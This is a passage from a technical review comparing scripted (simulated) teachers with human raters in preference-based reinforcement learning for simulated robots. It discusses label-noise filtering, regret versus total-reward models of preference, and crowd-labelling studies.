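Experiments on demonstrations suggest that systematic errors matter most when the learner models them incorrectly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who plan only a few steps ahead and may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning range. A learner that assumes occasional random slips infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than changing the kind did when the learner modelled it correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small mistake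 in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error shrank consistently as the assumed model came closer to the person's actual behaviour.

### Filtering out bad labels

B-Pref's mistake teacher became a common test for methods that try to handle bad labels. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It leaves a label out of training if the reward model gave the chosen clip a low probability, and reverses the label if that probability was below one in a thousand. It also trains the reward model before the first labels arrive, so that the filter has predictions to compare them with. The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, such as random errors. Systematic errors form a pattern of their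 own, so a filter like this could learn them and start rejecting correct labels.

RIME worked well when labels were flipped at random. Across five error rates up to 30%, its agents pressed the button 86% of the time on average, compared with 50% for PEBBLE's. RIME also doubled PEBBLE's score on Quadruped, but did no better on the running task Cheetah. Extra labels helped too, as expected when errors are random. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's success on the button task from 39% to 80%. *TREND* (2025) takes a related approach. It uses three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another, and a few expert demonstrations to give the agent a reliable start.

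Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 of their labels, and clearly beat PEBBLE. This is surprising, because on Walker RIME's score fell from 909 to 493 as the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. The tasks differ, but the result suggests that many of the students' disagreements with the reward function were not random. The students may have disagreed with it on clips that were nearly equal, or had a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that resemble human ones more closely.

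Such calls have had a limited effect on practice. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's errors to judgements of single clips. Its milder noise condition still uses B-Pref's original values of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues extended simulation beyond comparisons. From the true reward and a set of trained agents, they generated six kinds of feedback for ten simulated environments:

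- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

They added noise to the underlying reward instead of flipping finished labels. In comparisons, this mostly reverses pairs with similar rewards. If the noise moves each total by about half a point, it will often reverse a comparison between 4.5 and 4.3, but almost never one between 4.5 and 1. This is more plausible than flipping 10% of all labels at random, since people also find close pairs harder to judge.

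No kind of feedback was best everywhere, and comparisons, the usual choice, often did no better than the alternatives. Under noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from distinguishing too finely between nearly identical clips. That explanation would also fit B-Pref's result with ties.

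The ranking gives little guidance on which feedback to request from people. A simulated description contains the true average reward of a whole group of situations, a number that no person could supply. The comparison also depends on how much noise in a rating counts as equal to a given amount in a demonstration, which only measurements of people could settle. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve noise is a simple assumption and recommend fitting the noise to data from human experiments.

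### Errors with a pattern

Errors in human preference data for language models rarely look like labels flipped at a uniform rate. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), people typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors can also be skewed in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

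*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) brought such patterns into robot tasks by replacing B-Pref's constant ε with a function of the two clips. One of its teachers errs more when the clips look alike, another when the robot's motors work much harder in one clip than in the other, and a third when the reward model is least certain about the pair. Other teachers combine these rules. The third teacher is a particular problem for methods that request labels on uncertain pairs, a strategy that had worked well for Lee and colleagues on Quadruped.

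RIME was trained on eight kinds of patterned error at four error rates, and each result was compared with the result for random flips at the same rate. Patterned errors gave a lower final score in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. Many of the comparisons are uncertain because each setting had only five runs and scores differed widely between runs. In one Cheetah comparison, at a 40% error rate, the score was 309 with random flips and 2 when the errors fell on the least certain pairs. However, that simulated teacher mislabels every pair it targets, whereas a person who couldn't tell the two clips in a pair apart would label about half of such pairs correctly.

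Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three algorithms that have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of cases on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that only on Cheetah.

Patterned errors can also be harmless. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to label clips of a cart balancing a pole. The model got 46% of the labels wrong, yet the agent learned the task reasonably well, whereas randomly flipping the same share of labels ruined training. The model's mistakes were mostly on nearly identical images, where a wrong label matters little. The researchers consider such errors realistic imitations of human ones, but they leave the user studies that could confirm this to future work.

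Other simulations give the teacher a different goal or a different attitude to risk. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the simulated teacher uses those weights shifted in a random direction by an adjustable amount. If the shift is as large as the true weights and at right angles to them, a quarter of the labels are reversed, and they are the same ones every time. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates risk-sensitive people judging a robot as it moves through a crowd. A learner that assumed they were neutral about risk did not separate their attitude to uncertainty from their opinion of the outcomes. A learner that modelled risk did better, but it has so far been tested only with simulated users.

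*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each question according to how likely a cognitive bias is. In one test, three of the four answers to every question were biased, so a majority vote would always have failed. The adjusted model reached 68% accuracy, while versions with a fixed β chose the correct answer less than 2% of the time.

### Fitting the teacher to people

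A simulated teacher can also learn its errors from a person. In *GUIDE* (2024), a person gives an agent feedback in real time while a neural network learns to predict that feedback from the situation and the agent's action. The network can then take over when the person stops. This method doesn't require a theory of how people err. But the network always gives the same response to the same situation and action, so it smooths out the person's inconsistency and can't reproduce feedback that changes as the agent improves.

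Comparisons with real raters remain the best check on any of these teachers, but small details can bias the comparisons. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers label clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total true reward displayed above it. The rewards were meant as a rough guide, but they may have biased the volunteers' choices towards the oracle's. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares simulated ratings with human ones. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which the simulation never did, but agents trained on human ratings performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ones.

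## What people weigh when they compare two clips: a grid-world test

All of B-Pref's scripted teachers, even the short-sighted one, judge a clip by the rewards earned inside it. Most reward models are built on the same assumption about people, because they apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. One of their examples compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car hasn't crashed yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

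### Total reward and regret

For a clip of H steps, the usual rule adds up the true reward at each step:

total = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H)

The alternative also uses the value of a position, written V, which is the most reward an agent could still collect from there until the task ends. In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same position always has the same result, the clip's regret is

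regret = V(start) − (total + V(end))

The part in brackets is the best final score still possible after the clip. Regret is therefore the number of points that the agent's choices have cost it, and has nothing to do with how anybody feels. It is zero if every move was the best available and positive otherwise. To predict choices, Knox and colleagues put regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of totals, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

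P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret A − regret B))

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination. Each ordinary step costs 1 point, and the step onto the destination earns 50 and ends the task. The best possible score from here is 50 − 4 = 46. Three clips of two steps each start from this position:

| Clip | Total reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two steps towards the destination | −2 | 46 | 48 | 0 |
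| B: two steps away from it | −2 | 46 | 44 | 4 |
| C: two steps away, the second onto a coin worth 1 point | −1 | 46 | 44 | 3 |

An oracle that uses total reward rates A and B equally and prefers C to A. An oracle that uses regret prefers A to both B and C. If the raters are noisy, as the formula assumes, the total-reward model predicts they choose C over A 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts they choose A over C 95% of the time.

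### The delivery task

To find out which rule describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game on a ten-by-ten grid. A delivery van gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick. Some squares hold a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1.

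The team recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. It taught them the rules, with points expressed as dollars, and had them drive the van on practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers discarded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without. The remaining 50 people provided 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs.

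The researchers scored each rule by its average penalty, calculated as it is when fitting a reward model. Guessing 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69. The penalty was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 56% for the choice people made. Regret predicted choices better, but both rules were weak predictors. Some of the remaining penalty is unavoidable, since every answer of "same" adds a penalty of at least 0.69 under either rule. The team also deliberately included many pairs on which the rules disagree, so the gap between the rules' penalties could be smaller on ordinary clips.

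A more flexible formula gave separate weights to the clip's total reward, the value of its last position and the value of its first. Under the total-reward rule these weights would be 1, 0 and 0, and under regret they would be 1, 1 and −1. The best fit was 1, 0.94 and −0.53, with a penalty of 0.55. People gave the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward it earned on the way, but they gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the three formulas.

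Judging by regret also requires raters to recognise the best move. The grid was designed to make this difficult, but the game was small, raters had just learned its scoring, and the comprehension test removed those who had learned it badly. In a less familiar task, people may be worse at judging what the agent could have done.

### Why total reward can leave the goal undetermined

The two rules also differ in how much a learner could discover from unlimited labels. If people compare clips by total reward, a learner can add 2 points to every step without changing any predicted choice between clips of equal length, so the labels can't settle the reward's absolute level. But a step that lost 1 point would then earn 1, and the best plan would be to drive around forever and never reach the destination.

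The same change would alter regret labels, because it changes which moves are best. Knox and colleagues proved that regret labels on every possible pair of clips always determine the best behaviour. Only clips containing nothing but best moves have zero regret, so they are preferred to all other clips. Together, they show which moves are best in every position. Any reward function that reproduces all the labels must therefore make the same moves best, even if its numbers are different.

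Chance creates another problem for total reward. If the choice is between a certain 0 points and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10, the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. An oracle that compares total rewards always ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Labels based on regret change when the prize passes 10, because in a world with chance, regret is calculated from a decision's average result rather than the outcome that happened to occur.

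Noisy labels can carry information that an oracle's perfectly consistent labels lack. A noisy teacher prefers a much better clip more reliably than a slightly better one, so how often it chooses each clip shows how large the difference is. Knox and colleagues simulated ten small worlds in which a gamble could win 100 points or lose 1,000. The learner that assumed preferences depend on total reward found near-optimal behaviour in all ten from noisy labels, but in none from error-free ones. When the gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, it failed in all ten with either kind of label. The learner that assumed preferences depend on regret succeeded every time.

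The missing reward level also caused problems with real labels. The team first collected 1,437 labels on clips in which both vans made the same number of moves. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible result, the learner that assumed people judge clips by total reward scored −12.7, and the one that assumed they judge by regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected comparisons in which one clip finished early, and treated the time after the finish as worth 0 points. This set the reward's level, and with all the data both learners drove almost perfectly. With fewer labels, the regret learner still reached near-optimal driving more often. However, it needs more computation, because it has to re-estimate the best possible play each time it revises the reward.

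Many experiments avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Adding a constant to the reward at each step then cannot change which behaviour is best.

### When the wrong rule still works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why learners that assume people judge by total reward work as often as they do, even if people judge by regret. Such a learner, trained on regret labels, approximates how much each move falls short of the best one. If the approximation were exact, the best move in each position would score 0 and every other move would score less. An agent that treats these scores as rewards will choose the best moves, which is what the rater wanted.

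The learned scores are only approximate, however. If some are too high, the agent can earn a positive total by making a loop back to its starting point, and it may repeat the loop forever instead of finishing. Something similar may have happened in Pong and Breakout, where the rewards for hitting the ball were excessive, since a rater who judges decisions will approve of a hit whether or not it leads to a point.

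The choice of rule usually matters less for language models, because most training treats a whole reply as a single step and the standard method can be derived from either rule.

Evidence that people look beyond total reward also comes from outside grid worlds. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared their own labels with an oracle's on simulated robots and found that the two often disagreed. In a maze, the researchers took into account which way the robot was heading, but the oracle's labels did not. On some of the easier tasks, standard reward models did better with the oracle's labels than with human ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that tests with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information".

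The researchers' reward model uses what happened earlier in the clip and learns which moments to weight more heavily. With human labels, it led to an average score of 49 on four maze tasks, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for training on the true reward. The two reward models also use different kinds of neural network, so the new weighting may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers rated the clips themselves, so their labels may not resemble other people's.

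### Fitting people to the rule

The obvious response to these findings is to write a more realistic scripted teacher. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse and changed the conditions under which people label, so that their answers would match the rule the learner assumes. They used the delivery game again and tested three changes:

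- **Showing the figures.** Each clip appeared with its total reward or its regret. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then labelled clips without help. In a follow-up, they trained on the delivery game but labelled clips from an unfamiliar space game.
- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

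The table gives the share of labels that matched an error-free version of each rule.

| Change | Rule | People (changed / control) | Control | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
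| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's preferences matched regret more often than total reward, which supports the 2022 result. In the last three experiments, the control groups had seen only the running score during practice, which, if anything, should have pushed them towards total reward.

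Showing people the figures works, but researchers must already know the true reward to do so, in which case they don't need the labels. Training is more practical. Training on total reward raised agreement with that rule even in the new game. Training on regret had no effect there, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on total reward. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for total reward. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly increased agreement with its intended rule.

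The groups were small, and the significance tests treated labels as independent although each person gave about fifty. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded people unevenly, removing 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group trained on total reward, and only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret.

Better agreement didn't always produce a better reward model. After people were trained on total reward, their labels fitted that rule well, but the learner still did poorly because too few pairs contained a clip that ended early. Adding 50 synthetic labels on such pairs improved the results. Training people on regret helped the learner, and so did both reworded questions in the original game.

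### Clearer questions, or different answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their methods change how people express their goals without changing the goals. They considered whether training had only taught people the game's scoring better. If so, the labels should have fitted both total reward and regret better, but training on total reward made them fit regret worse than the controls' labels did. Training on regret did improve the fit to total reward, however, so some extra learning about the game may have played a part.

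A more serious objection is that the trained participants were no longer giving preferences. The researchers asked one group "which path has the highest score so far?", which is an arithmetic question. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, these participants averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The group trained on regret averaged 6.3 when asked about its own rule. Many people in the first group apparently gave answers they didn't fully believe. This does little harm in the delivery game, because everyone had learned the same scoring and the researchers could check the labels against it. If only the rater knows the goal, training her to ignore the van's direction may remove part of what she cares about, and researchers would have no score they could use to detect the loss.

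A vague question such as "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't solve the problem either, because each rater decides whether to judge results or decisions, and the learner still assumes one of the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both questions and keeping the answers separate. A winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, but buying a ticket may still be a bad decision, and a learner needs both judgements to understand what the person wants. Asking a clear question seems easier to defend than training people to follow a rule they partly reject. The more closely raters follow such a rule, the more they resemble a scripted teacher. Even after training, about a quarter of their labels in the delivery game broke the rule.

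## Fifty people per clip against a formula: the walking-robot study

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple asked whether results obtained with an oracle hold for people. They had fifty people judge every pair of clips and did ten runs with each kind of label. The 2017 comparison of human and oracle labels had only one human run per task, and one contractor's slip could mislabel a pair. In the 2024 study, human labels gave better results than the oracle's at the start of training and worse ones at the end, although the scoring favoured the oracle throughout.

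### Ten rounds of labels

The robot was the two-legged Walker, which B-Pref also uses, and its three tasks were to stand, walk and run. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. In ten rounds, spaced 20,000 steps apart from step 10,000 to step 190,000, the computer picked the 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, but if that answer was "cannot tell", the team discarded the pair. It discarded at most 27 pairs in a round. It then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random, so each agent learned from 1,000 labels in total. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave roughly 280,000 answers.

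For comparison, an oracle labelled clips by their total reward under each task's built-in formula. A third group of agents trained directly on that formula. The team normalised each agent's return against this third group's at the same point in training, then averaged the result over a stretch of training.

The ten runs with human labels used different samples from the same 200 pairs in each round, so they are less independent than runs with ten separate crowds would have been. They are still much better evidence than a single run.

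### An early lead and a late gap

| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round only | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
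| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first two rows come from a separate test. Before the first round, no agent had any information about its task, so people and the oracle could label the same clips. The agents then trained for another 20,000 steps.

People did better than the oracle, which is surprising because the oracle applied the same rule the team used for scoring. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the result. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing, and people often called two such clips equal. The oracle never did, so its labels trained the reward model to prefer some flailing over other flailing. This fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped, where ties also helped. An oracle with a tie threshold would have tested the explanation directly, but the team didn't try one.

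The lead of 0.05 on running is too small to mean much. In another test on the same task, the team treated a difference of 0.07 as within one standard deviation. A return of 1.01 means that the robot did about as well as an agent trained on the formula for the same short time. That agent had probably barely begun to learn, so the score doesn't show that the robot could run.

Overall, the two kinds of label gave almost the same results over the first 190,000 steps. The results diverged when labelling stopped and the agents kept training with fixed reward models. On the standing task, agents trained on the oracle's labels rose to 0.96, while those trained on human labels stayed at about 0.6.

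Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide an agent well once its clips all look nearly right. The reward model then lacks the information to score better behaviour the agent could still discover. Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents can exploit a frozen reward model even when its labels came from an oracle, so the freeze may have contributed to the gap. It can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle's reward models were frozen at the same step. Labelling stopped at step 190,000, so it isn't clear whether more human labels would have closed the gap.

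### Were the late clips harder to judge?

People find similar clips hard to compare. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave labellers pairs of clips with large, medium and small differences in true reward, including clips of the same walking task. The smaller the difference, the less often people expressed a preference and the less often their choice matched the formula. The walking labels in the study by Metcalf and colleagues follow this pattern, matching the oracle's less often in the last two rounds.

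The fifty raters agreed more in the last round than in the first, although they should have agreed less if judging had become harder. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its main findings include that labelling becomes more challenging, but its analysis of agreement suggests that the task becomes easier because more pairs contain one clearly better clip.

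Majority voting also makes individual error a weak explanation for the late gap. If each of fifty people independently recognises the better clip 60% of the time, more than half of them will choose it on 90% of pairs, and the worse clip will win on 6%. Voting corrects most individual errors, but it can't correct a misconception that everybody shares or reveal a difference that nobody can see.

The raters may well have shared a clear idea of good standing that differed from the one in the formula. Over all of training, their labels for standing matched the oracle's least often of the three tasks. Yet by the eighth round they agreed strongly with one another on most standing pairs, more than on walking or running. Standing also had by far the largest gap in the final results.

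In most projects, one person judges hundreds of pairs in a sitting, whereas this study used the majority answer of fifty people for each pair. In *LEMUR* (2026), for example, the human teachers were the paper's authors, and each gave 200 judgements in under half an hour. The paper describes this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a measure of how non-experts behave. With a kappa of only 0.1, one person's first-round labels would have been much noisier than the crowd's, so the early lead might disappear with a single rater. Metcalf and colleagues could have checked this by training on one randomly chosen answer per pair, though that wouldn't show the effect of fatigue.

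### Agreement and training results

Human labels didn't have to match the oracle's closely to produce similar agents. In the first round they matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet running had the smallest difference in return. These figures understate agreement on which clip was better, because the oracle never declared a tie, so every human tie counts as a mismatch.

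Nor did agreement among the raters guarantee a good agent. The team trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 random ones:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The random pairs did best on standing and walking, though they should have ranked in the middle on every task if agreement were all that mattered. Mu and colleagues saw something similar with a scripted teacher. When they selected only the pairs that their model rated easiest to tell apart, success at turning a dial was 61%, compared with 78% for a more varied selection. They suspect that the clearest pairs are too similar to one another, which could also explain why Metcalf and colleagues gained nothing by keeping only the pairs that people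 agreed on.

### The robot that ran when it should have walked

Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the formula that had produced the oracle's labels. Suppose the crowd prefers a relaxed stance with bent knees, while the formula rewards height. An agent with the relaxed stance might earn 600 points and a stiff, upright one 950, and this difference in taste would look like a failure of human feedback. This bias makes the early human lead more impressive and the late gap harder to interpret.

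Pictures of the agent that people trained to walk show it with both feet off the ground, so it is running. The pictures of the running agent are less clear, and Metcalf and colleagues remark that the two behaviours may even be swapped. The walking agent's score of 0.80 couldn't have shown this, because the formula for walking requires an upright body and a minimum forward speed but sets no maximum speed and doesn't check the feet. A robot can therefore earn full marks for walking by running, and an oracle would have approved of it too.

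The instructions may also have encouraged running. Metcalf and colleagues took their description of walking from the 2017 study, where contractors were told to judge that study's two-legged robot first by how far it moved to the right. People who followed that rule would have preferred a run to a slow walk. The raters are therefore hard to blame, and the experiment can't show whether people are better than a formula at telling the two gaits apart. Testing that would have required instructions that described walking and a score that penalised running.

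A fairer evaluation would show the finished agents to people who don't know how each was trained. Kim and colleagues made blind comparisons in their 2023 study of *Preference Transformer*, but they judged the agents themselves, and all the agents had learned from human labels.

Another solution is to grade agents on a measure that neither labeller supplied. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected labels from about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics, and discarded work that disagreed too often with an expert's. In a driving simulator, their scripted teacher labelled clips using a carefully designed reward with eight factors. The team then graded the agents by how often they completed the manoeuvre. The average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with direct training on the designed reward. The crowd's advantage came mostly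 from left turns, where the success rate was 70% with crowd labels and 52% with scripted ones. With only three tasks and three runs of each, this is modest evidence, but it shows that scripted labels can produce worse agents than crowd labels when the agents aren't graded on the scripted teacher's own reward.

Human labels can also outperform scripted ones when the grading favours the script. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on recorded play from five Atari games and graded them by the games' scores. Agents trained with crowd labels scored at least slightly higher than those trained with scripted labels in all five games, and much higher in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (about 11,300 against 8,200). Human labels had done badly in Breakout in 2018 and in Qbert in 2017. The recordings may have helped, because the agents didn't have to discover good play.

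### Do methods keep their order?

Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and to test which components matter. But they used only one method, PEBBLE with an extra training objective for the reward model, so their experiment can't show whether people and an oracle would rank two methods in the same order. A researcher choosing between methods needs to know that.

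Kim et al. and Yuan et al. each compared several reward models using human and synthetic labels. The simplest is a plain network that scores each step by itself. An LSTM, which is a network with a memory, and Kim et al.'s transformer also take earlier steps into account. All the agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings instead of new attempts. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are common algorithms for this that differ in how they keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. The scores below are averages. Robot-arm scores are success rates, and all others use a scale on which 100 is expert performance.

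| Study and tasks | Algorithm | Order with scripted labels | Order with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, mazes | IQL | Transformer 50.0, LSTM 39.0, plain 26.3 | Transformer 49.4, LSTM 24.3, plain 20.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, hopping and walking | IQL | LSTM 85.6, transformer 80.1, plain 79.6 | Transformer 83.7, LSTM 71.0, plain 62.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, robot arm | IQL | Transformer 77.6, plain 77.3, LSTM 73.4 | Transformer 74.7, plain 72.8, LSTM 68.7 |
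| Yuan and colleagues, hopping, walking and running | IQL | Plain 73.7, transformer 69.9 | Plain 73.3, transformer 69.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, same tasks | CQL | Transformer 52.1, plain 50.9 | Transformer 55.7, plain 50.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, same tasks | TD3BC | Plain 74.8, transformer 63.3 | Transformer 71.8, plain 51.9 |

The winner changes with the kind of label in two of the six comparisons. The change in Kim and colleagues' hopping and walking tasks depends on one of four sets of recordings, where the scores of both leading models had standard deviations of about 30 points or more between runs. Without that set, the transformer comes first with either kind of label.

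The reversal with TD3BC is more convincing. The plain network did better than the transformer on seven of the nine sets of recordings with scripted labels, but the transformer did better on seven with crowd labels. The plain network's score fell on all nine when crowd labels replaced scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer's ability to pick out important events brings it closer to human judgement. But with IQL, switching to the same crowd labels barely lowered the plain network's average score, so the weakness seems to come from combining that network with TD3BC.

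In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the agent without a reward model's scores, by making it act more like the preferred clip in each pair than like the rejected one. They compared this method with Kim and colleagues' transformer, combined with either IQL or CQL. On hopping, walking and running with human labels, the new method scored 78.8, the IQL combination 67.8 and the CQL combination 62.2. With scripted labels, the first two scores hardly changed, but the CQL combination did much worse. The ranking stayed the same, but the scripted results alone would have exaggerated how far the CQL combination trailed with human labels.

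Kim and colleagues' own labels disagreed substantially with the script's on every task, partly because they followed written instructions to mark down a robot that was falling or facing the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. As with Ant in 2017, the script did not include the human raters' rule. In one maze pair, it ranked the closer robot higher even though that robot had flipped over.

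Some of these recordings are also poor tests of any labels. Offline algorithms stay close to the behaviour in the recordings, so good recordings can produce a good agent even with a useless reward. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that received a reward of zero at every step scored 100.7 on one set of walking recordings, compared with 109.9 for the true reward. The paper's own method scored 90.8 on that set with human labels, so the labels seem to have been worse than no information. In Kim and colleagues' study, all three reward models scored between 108 and 111 on this set with either kind of label, but these scores are weak evidence about any of the models.

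Mu and colleagues avoided such recordings for this reason. On walking, their method scored 796 points to an earlier method's 646 with a scripted teacher that skipped close pairs, and 421 to 266 with people. In this case the two methods ranked the same with people as with the scripted teacher, though the human test had only three runs of 100 labels each.

### Accurate labels, closed drawers

Near-perfect agreement with the oracle doesn't guarantee success, even though modest agreement can be enough. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a simulated robot arm searched for movements that a model trained on preferences scored highly. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips of the arm opening a drawer. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the researcher had a preference, and the model trained on them predicted unseen comparisons better than any other model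 the team trained.

With a gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With a harder search for high scores, it failed in all 20 because it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. A model trained on 500 synthetic labels also did worse under the harder search, but left the drawer shut in only 9 of 20 runs. Biased grading can't explain the difference, since whether a drawer is open doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. On a second task, sliding a plate, human labels did better, leading to a true reward of 1,066 against 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs.

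An agreement rate covers only the labelled clips, and an intensive search can move the arm into positions that none of them show. Something similar may have happened to Metcalf and colleagues' standing robots, which trained for 310,000 steps after the last label.

Very low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two sets of recordings of a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradicted the true reward on 60% and 55% of pairs, and treats this as noise. If the errors were random, labels with so many of them would be useless or worse. Yet An and colleagues, who probably used the same published labels, reached an average of 75.7 on these tasks, measured by the true reward. IQL and CQL, trained directly on that reward, averaged only 52.6 and 43.3. The labels may contain information that the formula lacks, or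 they may have mattered little, because An and colleagues' method pulls the agent towards recorded behaviour and some of these recordings were human demonstrations.

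## Demonstrations by trained agents and by people

A demonstration records every movement, including how fast it is, where it hesitates and when it ends, while a preference label records only a choice. Programs and people can therefore differ in many more ways when they demonstrate a task, even if both complete it. These differences can change which learning method works best. In the largest comparison so far, several design choices that suited a trained agent's demonstrations were wrong for human demonstrations.

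### Learning from a discriminator

In imitation learning, a system learns to behave like a demonstrator without seeing the true reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, but its errors compound. A robot that errs on 1% of its steps has an 87% chance of erring at least once in 200 steps, and a single error can take it to a position that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

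Adversarial imitation learning lets the agent practise, and uses a second network, the discriminator, to score its attempts. Three steps repeat throughout training:

1. The agent acts, and the computer stores what it did.
2. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of moments from the demonstrations and from the agent's own behaviour. For each moment it outputs D, the estimated probability that the moment came from the demonstrator.
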